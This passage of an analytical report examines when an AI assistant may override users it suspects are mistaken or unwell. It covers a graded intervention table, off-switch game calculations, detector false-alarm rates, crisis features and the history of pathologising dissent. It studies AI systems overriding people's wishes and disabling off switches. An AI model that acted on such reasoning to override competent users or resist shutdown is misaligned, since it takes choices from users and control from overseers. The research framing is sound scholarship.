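Both sides in the table agree that a wish that appeared last week, comes and goes, and disappears with treatment was very probably a symptom or a crisis. They disagree about a wish with none of these features. Someone who treats even a lasting, stable and well-explained wish as a symptom should be able to say what would change their mind. If nothing would, their view doesn't depend on any evidence about the person. Supporters of assisted dying have a similar difficulty, because "no prospect of improvement" is a forecast that nobody can test once the patient has died.

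An AI assistant can notice a person's reasons for wanting to die and whether they stay the same while the person keeps talking to it, but it can't learn from a conversation how treatment, company or a better job would affect the wish. It will therefore often have good grounds to suspect a crisis, but hardly ever enough evidence to conclude that the person has made a considered decision to die.

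## What an AI may do once it suspects an error

An AI that suspects a mistake has many options besides obeying and taking over. For example, Fred has felt low for two weeks and wants his AI assistant to withdraw him from his course. The table lists six ways the assistant could respond, from least to most interference, and what would justify each.

| Response | Confidence that he is mistaken | Harm if he goes ahead | Can anyone undo the response? | Consent |
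|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform: tell him he can't rejoin until autumn | Very little, since the fact is useful anyway | Any | Nothing to undo | Not needed |
| Ask: find out what has changed | A reasonable doubt | More than trivial | It costs him a minute | Not needed |
| Delay: hold the form overnight | A fair chance that he will change his mind soon | Hard to reverse | Yes, unless a deadline passes | Best agreed beforehand |
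| Decline: refuse to submit the form | Probable error | Serious | Yes, if he can submit it himself | Not needed, but he must know |
| Alert: tell his sister | Strong evidence | Danger to life | No, because she can't forget it | Needed in advance, except in an emergency |
| Override: keep him enrolled | Near certainty that he can't decide | Grave and permanent | Only if it is brief | An earlier instruction, or an emergency with no time for anything milder |

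By these standards, the assistant may tell Fred about the autumn rule, ask what has changed, and perhaps hold the form until morning. It shouldn't ring his sister about a course. If he also said he wanted to die, an alert would be much easier to justify, but keeping him enrolled would not.

The order can change with the circumstances. Delaying a request overnight overrides it if the deadline is midnight. Declining is mild when Fred can fill in the form himself, but it may decide the outcome for someone who is paralysed and does everything through the assistant. Asking someone over and over whether they are sure also becomes pressure.

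### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies mathematically when an AI that is trying to serve someone would let that person stop it. The paper describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

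A robot that deals with a perfectly rational person never loses by waiting for that person's decision. If the person lets it act, the action must be good for them, and if they switch it off, they have prevented a mistake. So the robot has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is fairly confident that its action is good.

Real people make mistakes, and this changes the result. Say that keeping Fred enrolled is worth +10 to him if his low mood has misled him and −10 if he really wants to leave. The assistant puts the chance that he has been misled at 0.6. If it acts without asking, the expected value is:

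0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant lets Fred decide, and he makes the wrong choice with probability e, the expected value is:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Letting Fred decide is worth 6 if he never errs and 4 if he errs 20% of the time. If he errs 40% of the time, it is worth 2, the same as acting without asking, and above that rate the assistant overrides him. This threshold equals the assistant's own chance of being wrong. Whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size, an AI that reasons this way defers only to people it considers less error-prone than itself. If it were 95% sure it was right about Fred, it would override him once it thought he erred more than 5% of the time.

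Higher stakes can lower the threshold further. If the intervention might save Fred's life, so success is worth +100 while a mistake is still worth −10, acting has an expected value of 56 and letting him decide has an expected value of 60 − 64e. The assistant then overrides him if it estimates that e is above about 6%, and few people in distress would seem more reliable than that.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which an AI is right to override a person. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it. They add that this argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The danger is that an AI might wrongly treat a competent adult like the toddler.

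They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (how closely the person's choice tracks the value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

More uncertainty therefore makes the robot more willing to wait, provided the person's choices carry some information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough, since Fred's assistant is only 60% sure and still overrides him if it puts e at 0.5. Designers can't solve this by making an AI doubt everything, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that doubts more than the evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has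 many actions to choose from.

They also rely on the noisy-choice model, which fits mental illness poorly. In that model, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, whereas someone with severe depression may be least reliable about the most important decision. The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. An assistant with years of Fred's messages has plenty of other sources. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the result assumes an AI already trying to serve the person, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

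### When an objection counts as a symptom

Suppose the assistant is 60% confident in its plan to keep Fred enrolled and puts his error rate at 0.2. It proposes the plan, and he objects. The chance that he needs help and objects by mistake is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The chance that he wants to leave and objects correctly is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The assistant should therefore lower its confidence in the plan from 60% to 27% (0.12 out of 0.44) and withdraw him as he asked.

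Now suppose the assistant takes the objection itself as a sign of depression and raises e to 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.42 for a mistaken objection and 0.12 for a correct one, so its confidence rises to 78%. Fred's objection hasn't changed, but it now makes the assistant more confident that it should overrule him. He can't change its mind by arguing further, because it would treat each new argument as another symptom.

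To be consistent, an assistant that put Fred's error rate e at 0.7 would also have to distrust his agreement. If he said yes to the plan, the assistant's confidence in it should drop from 60% to 39%. An assistant that dismisses his refusals but accepts his agreement isn't estimating his error rate.

The obvious safeguard is for the assistant to estimate e before making the proposal, using evidence such as whether Fred can explain the consequences of leaving, and not to raise e just because he disagrees. His reasons for disagreeing may still reveal a problem. If he says that impostors have replaced all his tutors, the assistant learns something about his judgement from that claim rather than from the fact that he objected.

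### When obedience costs value

Always obeying can also lead an AI to do what the person doesn't want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that takes orders from someone who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then act on those preferences instead of following each order literally. If Fred has asked for decaf every evening for a year and one night just says "coffee", decaf is probably the better guess.

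"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a robot's model is accurate and the person isn't perfectly rational, the best robot that infers the person's preferences from their orders does better on average than one that always obeys. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative. In the long run, it follows an order only when that order is the best one.

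Whether a robot should override a person who seems mistaken depends on whether its model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose Fred's assistant judges courses by salary and difficulty but can't represent boredom. If Fred is bored by a course he is doing well in, and the course leads to a good job, his wish to leave looks like an error. In simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

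Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and tries to fit its model to each one separately. If it often can't represent any preferences that would make an order sensible, it should suspect the model and go on obeying. An assistant could do something similar with Fred. If his requests repeatedly make no sense to the assistant, it should consider that he may have a motive its designers left out, such as faith, boredom or loyalty to a friend, before it concludes that he is unwell.

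Their simulated people have fixed preferences and make random mistakes, so the results don't show how often real users would benefit from disobedience. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

### Why most alerts would be wrong

An AI that watches for suicidal users is looking for something rare, which makes even an accurate detector wrong most of the time. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk. The detector flags 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its *specificity*). Among a million users, the result is:

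| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts are correct, or about 12%.

The 0.15% rate is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) puts the number of users who discuss suicide or self-harm at more than a million a week. These estimates cover only what people type, so they miss anyone who hides their intentions. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, if the same detector judged messages one at a time, only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

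Some detectors do better than this example and some much worse. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared a filter from the health company Verily with general safety filters from OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. They used 1,800 messages generated by language models and 794 from an existing NVIDIA dataset, all labelled by clinicians. The last column applies the 0.15% rate to their results:

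| Filter | Messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily's | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16% |
| OpenAI | Verily's | 41.9% | 99.9% | 39% |
| NVIDIA | Verily's | 75.9% | 75.6% | 0.5% |
| Verily | NVIDIA's | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA's | 88.2% | 89.9% | 1.3% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA's | 90.7% | 88.6% | 1.2% |

The 39% rests on a single false alarm among 900 harmless messages, and OpenAI's filter missed more than half of the crises in that test. The harmless messages were about things like appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. Verily's set also included crises, such as neglect, that some of the general filters weren't designed to detect. On the NVIDIA messages, about 99 of every 100 alerts from any of the filters would be wrong at this rate.

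Nelson and colleagues conclude that the best filters will raise many false alarms when crises are rare, and that people need to check the alerts. They conclude this even though all but one of them work for Verily and own shares in it. They tested single messages, and filters tend to do worse in long conversations.

Human review would help a lot. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the true alerts in the first example and reject 90% of the false ones. They would confirm 1,215 true alerts and about 999 false ones, so 55% of the confirmed alerts would be correct. But the detector and reviewers together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk.

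Whether such a system is accurate enough to use depends mainly on what happens after an alert. Showing a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it wastes a moment of their time. Telling their families that they may be suicidal would expose private conversations and frighten people needlessly, and sending the police could be dangerous.

### What companies do about suicide risk

Companies mostly use the milder responses. Anthropic runs a small model that scans conversations with its chatbot Claude for possible suicidal thoughts. When the model flags a conversation, a banner offers a helpline, a chat with a trained professional, or resources for the user's country. The model also flags fiction about suicide, which matters little when the result is a banner but would be a serious fault if the system called people's relatives. Anthropic trains Claude to respond with compassion and suggest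 human support.

ChatGPT may encourage a user to contact a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. OpenAI trains it to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to offer local crisis resources. Refusing is easy to defend because the harm can't be undone, and a user who was never at risk loses only some information. In October 2025, OpenAI made the Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behaviour, more explicit that models should watch for indirect signs of suicide risk and support users' relationships with other people.

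OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult to be alerted if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept within a week. If automated systems detect such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out to them first. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a concerning way and asking them to check in, with no details of the chats.

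This arrangement meets the conditions for an alert better than a system that contacts relatives without permission. The user chooses the contact beforehand, is told that an alert may be sent before it goes out, and can trust that a person has checked it. But it is weaker than Ulysses's arrangement with his crew, because the user can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis. This lets users prevent an alert they no longer want, but also lets them cancel the help they had arranged for such a crisis.

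The feature only helps people who know about it. In September, NPR reported that a new user had signed up without seeing any mention of it. When she asked about it in the voice version, which doesn't yet support the feature, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when it detects suicidal thoughts in a typed chat. The company also said adoption was good, but gave no numbers.

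Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had lived through suicidal crises said they wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that someone who had never told anyone would respond to a chatbot's suggestion, since people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden.

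*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died in 2024, before Trusted Contact existed. Nobody can know whether she would have used it, but an opt-in system can easily miss people like her. Alerting a relative without consent might reach more of them, but it might also lead others to stop telling the chatbot anything.

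### Missed risk and needless withdrawal

Chatbots can fail suicidal users by saying something harmful, by missing the danger, or by backing away when they notice it. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) tested five models on 2,046 messages and used another model to grade the replies on a scale designed by experts. Several models handled explicit statements fairly reliably, but all of them did worse with indirect signs and relied heavily on stock replies. Some models gave many more harmful answers than others.

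Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 therapists and trainees to play clients talking to an open model called OLMo-2-32b. Each new message revealed another risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Judd and colleagues cite evidence that asking about suicide doesn't give people the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. They tested only one model with five sequences of messages, so other chatbots may behave differently.

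A model that recognises the danger doesn't necessarily respond better. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people and two other collections. On the Reddit posts, between 18% and 64% of replies, depending on the model, had at least one fault, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information. Goel and colleagues then added labels to the posts identifying their suicide-related themes. With the labels, Llama-3.1-8B refused to engage with 1.2% of the Reddit posts, down from 12.9%, but the share of its replies with faults rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Across the collections, the new faults included irrelevant helplines and unwarranted recommendations for drastic steps.

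Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. They describe how to respond in proportion to the danger, at three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model focuses on immediate safety and connecting the person with others. At the middle level, it acknowledges the distress and asks directly about safety, and at the lowest it just engages with empathy. These instructions significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and when the models had both the instructions and the labels, only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. Another model judged the replies and may have rewarded the features that the instructions asked for, but the improvement is still large.

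Anthropic's own tests show that long conversations are harder. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. It refused just 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research, so it could be cautious about real danger without often turning researchers away.

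OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are meant to deal with risk that builds up slowly. These short notes carry signs of danger from one chat to another for a limited time. The company reports that they improved safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm tests by 39%, but doesn't give the rates before and after. A note could save someone whose last message seems harmless. It could also lead an assistant to expect more errors from a user before the user has said anything that day. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes, which users would have to see in order to correct.

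### Who should set the limits

Soft paternalism would let Fred's assistant hold the form overnight to find out whether his choice is voluntary, but not keep him enrolled if he still wanted to leave after a calm week. The rule is a good one for a helper who can tell whether a choice is voluntary, but a chatbot usually can't. If only 12% of its alerts are correct, most of the people it interferes with won't meet the rule's condition. In practice, the rule mostly supports asking the person, because that is how the chatbot would learn whether the choice is voluntary.

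Another proposal would hold AI companies to *fiduciary duties*, the duties of loyalty and care that lawyers and trustees owe to people who depend on them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that online companies that hold personal data should owe similar duties to their users. These duties address whose interests the AI serves, which soft paternalism overlooks. A company may want to keep a lonely user chatting, or to alert someone mainly to protect itself from a lawsuit. A loyal adviser would ignore both motives. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users.

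Lawyers are fiduciaries, and under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer whose client seems impaired must keep up a normal relationship with them as far as possible. The lawyer may take protective action only if the client faces substantial harm and can't adequately look after their own interests, and may reveal only as much about the client as that protection requires. Trusted Contact's short message follows the same principle of limited disclosure. But unlike a chatbot, which applies one standard to millions of strangers, a lawyer has met the client and can lose their licence for getting it wrong.

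*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating anyone's preferences as the target of alignment, partly because preferences change and conflict. It proposes that each AI instead follow standards that suit its social role. Everyone the system affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a narrower system would follow the norms of its task.

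Role-based norms would spare an AI some judgements that it makes badly. Fred's assistant would need to know only that a good assistant points out the autumn rule, asks once, and then submits the form. It wouldn't have to work out whether Fred's true self wants the course. A crisis counselling service could have different norms, and people who used it would know what to expect. The norms could also settle beforehand who may receive an alert, so that the assistant didn't have to recalculate e during an argument.

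The agreement would be hard to reach because parents, doctors, companies and people who have been suicidal would probably want different rules, and the people most likely to receive an unwanted alert may have the least influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda rather than a finished argument. Laukkonen and colleagues would leave more to the individual, letting each person choose between a system that simply follows instructions and one that supports their long-term aims. That works well for Fred's course but less well for someone who switches to the first kind during a crisis, so it might be worth agreeing in advance on a waiting period before the switch takes effect.

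People would probably accept a rule that an assistant, whatever its role, must say when it is acting on a suspicion about someone's mind and must let that person object to a human. Fred could then tell a human that he is just bored by the course, not depressed about it.

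## How disfavoured values come to be called illness

Fred's right to object to a human protects him only if that human doesn't take the objection as another sign of depression. Doctors have made this mistake with whole groups of people, after deciding that a value they disliked was an illness. *Pathologising* means treating a belief, a value or a way of life as illness without adequate grounds. Doctors have done this in very different societies, and many of them were sincere.

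### Running away as a disease

In 1849 the Louisiana State Medical Convention asked a group of doctors to investigate conditions supposedly peculiar to Black people. According to *The persistence of history*, Samuel Cartwright, a New Orleans physician, led the group. In 1851 Cartwright claimed in *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* that enslaved people ran away because of a mental disease he called drapetomania, whose diagnostic symptom was running away.

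Cartwright took his standard of health from his own reading of the Bible. He believed that God meant Black people to be submissive, and that they would not run away if a master kept them that way, fed them and protected them. He blamed escapes on masters who were cruel and on masters who treated slaves as equals. If slaves became sulky and dissatisfied, he advised the master to find the cause and remove it. If they were dissatisfied "without cause", he favoured whipping them to prevent escape. The master decided what counted as a cause, and wanting to be free did not, so under his scheme a complaint about slavery itself was an early symptom of illness.

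Cartwright had another diagnosis for slaves who broke tools and ruined crops. He admitted that the damage looked deliberate, but he put it down to a dull mind and numb nerves. Northern doctors thought slavery caused such behaviour. Cartwright blamed freedom instead, claiming that nearly all free Black people had the disease too, unless a white person directed them.

According to Real Psychiatry (2021), the historian Christopher Willoughby places drapetomania far outside the medical norms of its day, though other doctors often deferred to Cartwright even when they disagreed with him. An editorial of December 1854, *Dr. Cartwright on “Drapetomania”*, mocked the idea. Its northern author claimed that the patients he had seen never went to bed and kept travelling north, and that the disease disappeared beyond the Great Lakes. He compared it to a similar condition he had noticed in schoolboys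 who skipped lessons, for which the recommended treatment was the same.

So people at the time could see what was wrong with the diagnosis without later science. Emancipation probably did more to end it than any medical argument, but the thinking behind it survived. In 1887 the northern psychiatrist Judson Andrews argued that freedom had damaged Black Americans' mental health, citing a 285% rise in recorded insanity among them between 1870 and 1880. That figure can't show whether more people were ill or doctors had begun to diagnose people they used to ignore.

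### Homosexuality in the diagnostic manual

Churches condemned homosexuality long before psychiatrists studied it. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) traces how doctors began to study it in the nineteenth century. In 1886 the psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing classed sexual behaviour that couldn't lead to children as pathological. Sigmund Freud later wrote that homosexuality "cannot be classified as an illness". But after his death in 1939, most psychoanalysts came to agree with Sandor Rado that heterosexuality was the only biological norm. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in the first edition of its diagnostic manual.

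The doctors who considered homosexuality an illness drew mainly on their own patients, and some theories came from studies of prisoners. A psychiatrist who meets gay men only when they are unhappy enough to seek treatment will easily conclude that gay men are unhappy. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients. The gay men showed no more signs of disturbance than the heterosexual men. American psychiatrists mostly ignored this research.

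Psychoanalysts claimed to cure homosexuality but never properly verified their cures. Others tried aversive conditioning, which pairs a desire with something unpleasant. *The weight of harm* mentions a 1970 conference talk on this method that activists disrupted. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, addressed the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting in disguise because he feared for his career. Some gay activists had accepted the diagnosis because "ill" seemed an improvement on "immoral", so their agreement was weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

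Protests at the American Psychiatric Association's conventions, rather than a single discovery, led it to reconsider whether homosexuality was a disorder, according to *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*. Robert Spitzer, who chaired a subcommittee on the question, asked what the other disorders in the association's manual had in common. He concluded that nearly all regularly caused distress or a general impairment in social functioning, and that homosexuality didn't. *Mental Disorder*, a paper on how to define the term, quotes his objection to "a label of sickness for individuals who insist that they are well". The association's board removed the diagnosis on 15 December 1973. Opponents of the decision demanded a referendum, and 58% of the 10,000 members who voted upheld it.

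Spitzer's test is based on what a condition does to a person, whereas the defence of "pathological values" in anorexia is based on what caused the value. His test works less well when other people cause the distress. Until 1987 the association kept a replacement diagnosis for gay people who were unhappy about their orientation. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. A gay man whose employer would sack him for being gay has good reason to be distressed, and his distress isn't a fault in his mind.

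### Dissent as schizophrenia

In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said of people who might call for opposition to communism that "clearly the mental state of such people is not normal". Van Voren (2016), in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*, explains how psychiatrists came to act on that idea. From 1950 the authorities allowed only one view of psychiatry, which gave Andrei Snezhnevsky's Moscow School a near monopoly. The school's main diagnosis for dissidents was "sluggish schizophrenia". According to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, this diagnosis required none of the usual psychotic symptoms and often rested on indirect signs and minor personality changes.

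Van Voren (2021) recounts in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* how Soviet psychiatrists forcibly hospitalised thousands of dissenters. Unlike a prison sentence, hospitalisation could last for as long as a dissenter kept their views. The diagnosis also saved officials from answering those views. According to van Voren, the leaders of the psychiatric school behind the diagnosis knew what they were doing, but most ordinary psychiatrists had no contact with colleagues abroad and sincerely believed that their patients were ill.

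*By any Other Name …* quotes the memoir of Leonid Plyushch, a Ukrainian mathematician and dissident. Plyushch asked to be examined in hospital, with objective tests and a psychiatrist he or his wife trusted. The psychiatrist Snezhnevsky replied that brain recordings, psychological tests and biochemistry all proved nothing. When he asked why Plyushch distrusted doctors he didn't know, Plyushch said he knew them from samizdat, the banned writing that dissidents copied and passed around. If no test could count for or against the diagnosis, Plyushch had no way to show that he was well.

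Pressure from foreign psychiatrists helped to end the practice. The Soviet psychiatric society left the World Psychiatric Association in 1983 and returned conditionally in 1989. The practice almost stopped after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Van Voren reports that individual cases have become more common since 2000, particularly in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. He also describes a case in the Netherlands, where the Ministry of Defence falsified a social worker's diagnoses to silence him. Only countries that permit a single ideology seem to have done this systematically.

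### When a denial counts as a symptom

In each case, people with authority treated their own way of life as the healthy one. They called departures from it symptoms and looked for the cause inside the person rather than in how others treated that person. Objecting did little good, because Cartwright read discontent as a sign that an enslaved person was about to run away, and Soviet psychiatrists read opposition to the state as a sign of schizophrenia.

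American psychiatry fits this last step less well. Psychiatrists kept calling homosexuality an illness despite the protests of people who said they were well, but that isn't quite the same as treating the protests as symptoms. The replacement diagnosis even depended on people's own view of their orientation, because it applied only to those who were unhappy about it.

Doctors do sometimes have good reason to discount a denial. Many people with psychosis don't believe they are ill, and Appelbaum counts disbelief that comes from a delusion as a failure of appreciation. But people who are well deny being ill too. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that a user is psychotic, and tells her so. Suppose also that 80% of psychotic people would deny it, and 98% of everyone else. If she denies it, the chance that she is psychotic is:

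(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 8.3%

Her denial should make the assistant slightly less suspicious that she is ill. A bare denial could count as a symptom only if ill people denied illness more often than well people do, and well people almost always deny it. Any reasons she gives are separate evidence.

### How an AI could repeat this

An AI could make the same mistake with Ruth, the widowed chemistry teacher who wants to join a silent religious order, without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains an assistant on millions of human judgements about which life choices are errors. Few of the people making these judgements have wanted to join a religious order, and most assume that a widow who does so is acting out of grief. The assistant learns to expect that a 52-year-old teacher will want to keep her job and see her friends. When Ruth asks for help with her application,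 the assistant rates her choice as a probable mistake because the choice doesn't match its forecast.

Ruth says she has thought about this for months. If the assistant takes that as a sign of how deep her grief is, it lowers its estimate of her reliability, perhaps far enough to override her. Its developers might never notice the problem, because the assistant agrees with the people who trained it and its accuracy scores look excellent. The developers needn't dislike nuns, just as most Soviet psychiatrists needn't have been cynics. The training data could also repeat the error that Hooker exposed, if the people who write online about joining strict orders are mostly those who regret it.

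Yudkowsky raised a similar problem about humanity as a whole. He asked whether the programmers of a very powerful AI should look at the future it would create before letting it act, and whether "the past [should] have a veto over the future". He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have doubted whether to end slavery if doing so led to that future. Yudkowsky thinks any good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies people today, because moral improvement changes what people accept.

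If Yudkowsky is right, horror is a poor test of a future, because a good future might horrify people just as a terrible one would. He still considers having the outcome checked by a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at it and answer only yes or no, but he leaves open whether this would be necessary.

An assistant that learns what is normal from existing writing will tend to repeat past judgments about which values are healthy. If a company had trained one on American psychiatry textbooks in 1965, it would have advised a gay man to seek treatment, and most psychiatrists would have rated the advice highly. Nobody can list today's equivalent errors, but Yudkowsky names keeping chimpanzees in cages as one practice that later generations may find monstrous. An assistant might judge a woman obsessive for giving up her career to campaign against those cages, even though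 her grandchildren might admire her for it. Many unusual values will never become popular, and some are cruel, but a value's rarity is very weak evidence that it comes from illness.

### Instructions to watch for psychosis

Some chatbots already have standing instructions to look for signs of mental illness. Anthropic's *System prompts*, in a copy from October 2025, tells its chatbot Claude to avoid reinforcing the related beliefs if it notices signs that someone may "unknowingly" be experiencing mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. Claude should share its concerns openly, without sugar-coating them or being infantilising, and can suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. It should also watch for a growing detachment from reality, even when a conversation starts with seemingly harmless ideas.

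The word "unknowingly" is reasonable, because people in a first episode of psychosis often don't recognise it. But it also means that a user's belief that she is well can't easily settle whether she is. Under the instruction, Claude doesn't have to treat a denial as a symptom, but it has no guidance on what should make it drop a suspicion.

Anthropic also told Claude that reminders might appear at the end of a user's message in long conversations, but the published prompt doesn't give their wording. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, quotes text that users saw in Claude's reasoning log. The text instructs Claude to stop opening its replies with praise, examine users' theories critically and watch for the same psychiatric symptoms. Fitzgerald complains that Claude turned from a collaborator into a suspicious critic, whatever the conversation was about. One user he quotes said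 that every long conversation ended up being about the reminders.

Fitzgerald gives anecdotes but no counts, so we can't tell from his article how often this happened. His complaint about timing is still partly persuasive. Some people have long conversations because they are losing touch with reality, but others are writing novels or fixing software. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, if a detector were as accurate as the one whose suicide alerts were right 12% of the time, only about 6% of its alerts would be right.

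Fitzgerald wants safety measures to work invisibly so that users don't feel watched, but this remedy seems worse than the problem. A user who can't see that an assistant suspects her of mania can't correct the assistant, whereas Plyushch at least knew his diagnosis. Fitzgerald also suggests letting people consent to such monitoring or opt out, which is better, although someone who is becoming manic may well opt out.

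Anthropic has kept changing the instructions. In late 2025, when it gave Claude a memory of earlier chats, it added rules against letting users become emotionally dependent on Claude, and some users complained that these treated ordinary thanks as a warning sign. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic had still not published important parts of Claude's instructions. He relied partly on what Claude told him, which may be inaccurate.

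### Delusions that chatbots confirm

These instructions respond to a real danger. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In some of them, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or users' claims to a grand spiritual identity, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and acted on them in the real world.

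In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested how much models differ. They created 30 fictional users based on 40 real case reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Some believed an AI was sentient or godlike, some depended on one emotionally, and others thought they had received a spiritual revelation. Another model played these users in conversations where they grew more distressed and ended up talking about harming themselves or others. Each user also had a matched version with the same distress but no delusion.

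| Model | Replies that confirmed a delusion to some degree |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 | Under 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B | 53–61% |

For matched users without a delusion, every model stayed below 6%. The weaker models recognised distress about equally well in both versions but often failed to act on it when it was part of a delusion. For example, Llama-3.1-8B offered help when a distressed user disclosed self-harm, but praised the same behaviour as meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose. Failures increased as a model accepted more of the user's premises, but not as it showed more sympathy.

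A model confirmed fewer delusions when it had to assess whether the user was delusional and then plan how to respond. Having it assess the user's distress before replying didn't help. This is uncomfortable because the remedy requires the same judgement that Cartwright and Snezhnevsky abused, and the models that most needed the remedy were unreliable at making it. Aquilina and colleagues also didn't include users who were well but had unusual beliefs, so a model could score perfectly on their test by treating every religious experience as a delusion.

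Clinicians can avoid part of this problem by sympathising with a person's fear without agreeing with the belief behind it. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to develop criteria for such replies. A reply fails if it endorses or builds on a delusion. It also fails if it calls the user or their beliefs delusional, paranoid or symptoms of illness, because a label may be stigmatising and put people off treatment, and because language models aren't qualified to diagnose. Two human raters applied the seven criteria to 64 replies and agreed well (a kappa of 0.80). The best AI judge agreed almost as well with their final ratings (0.75).

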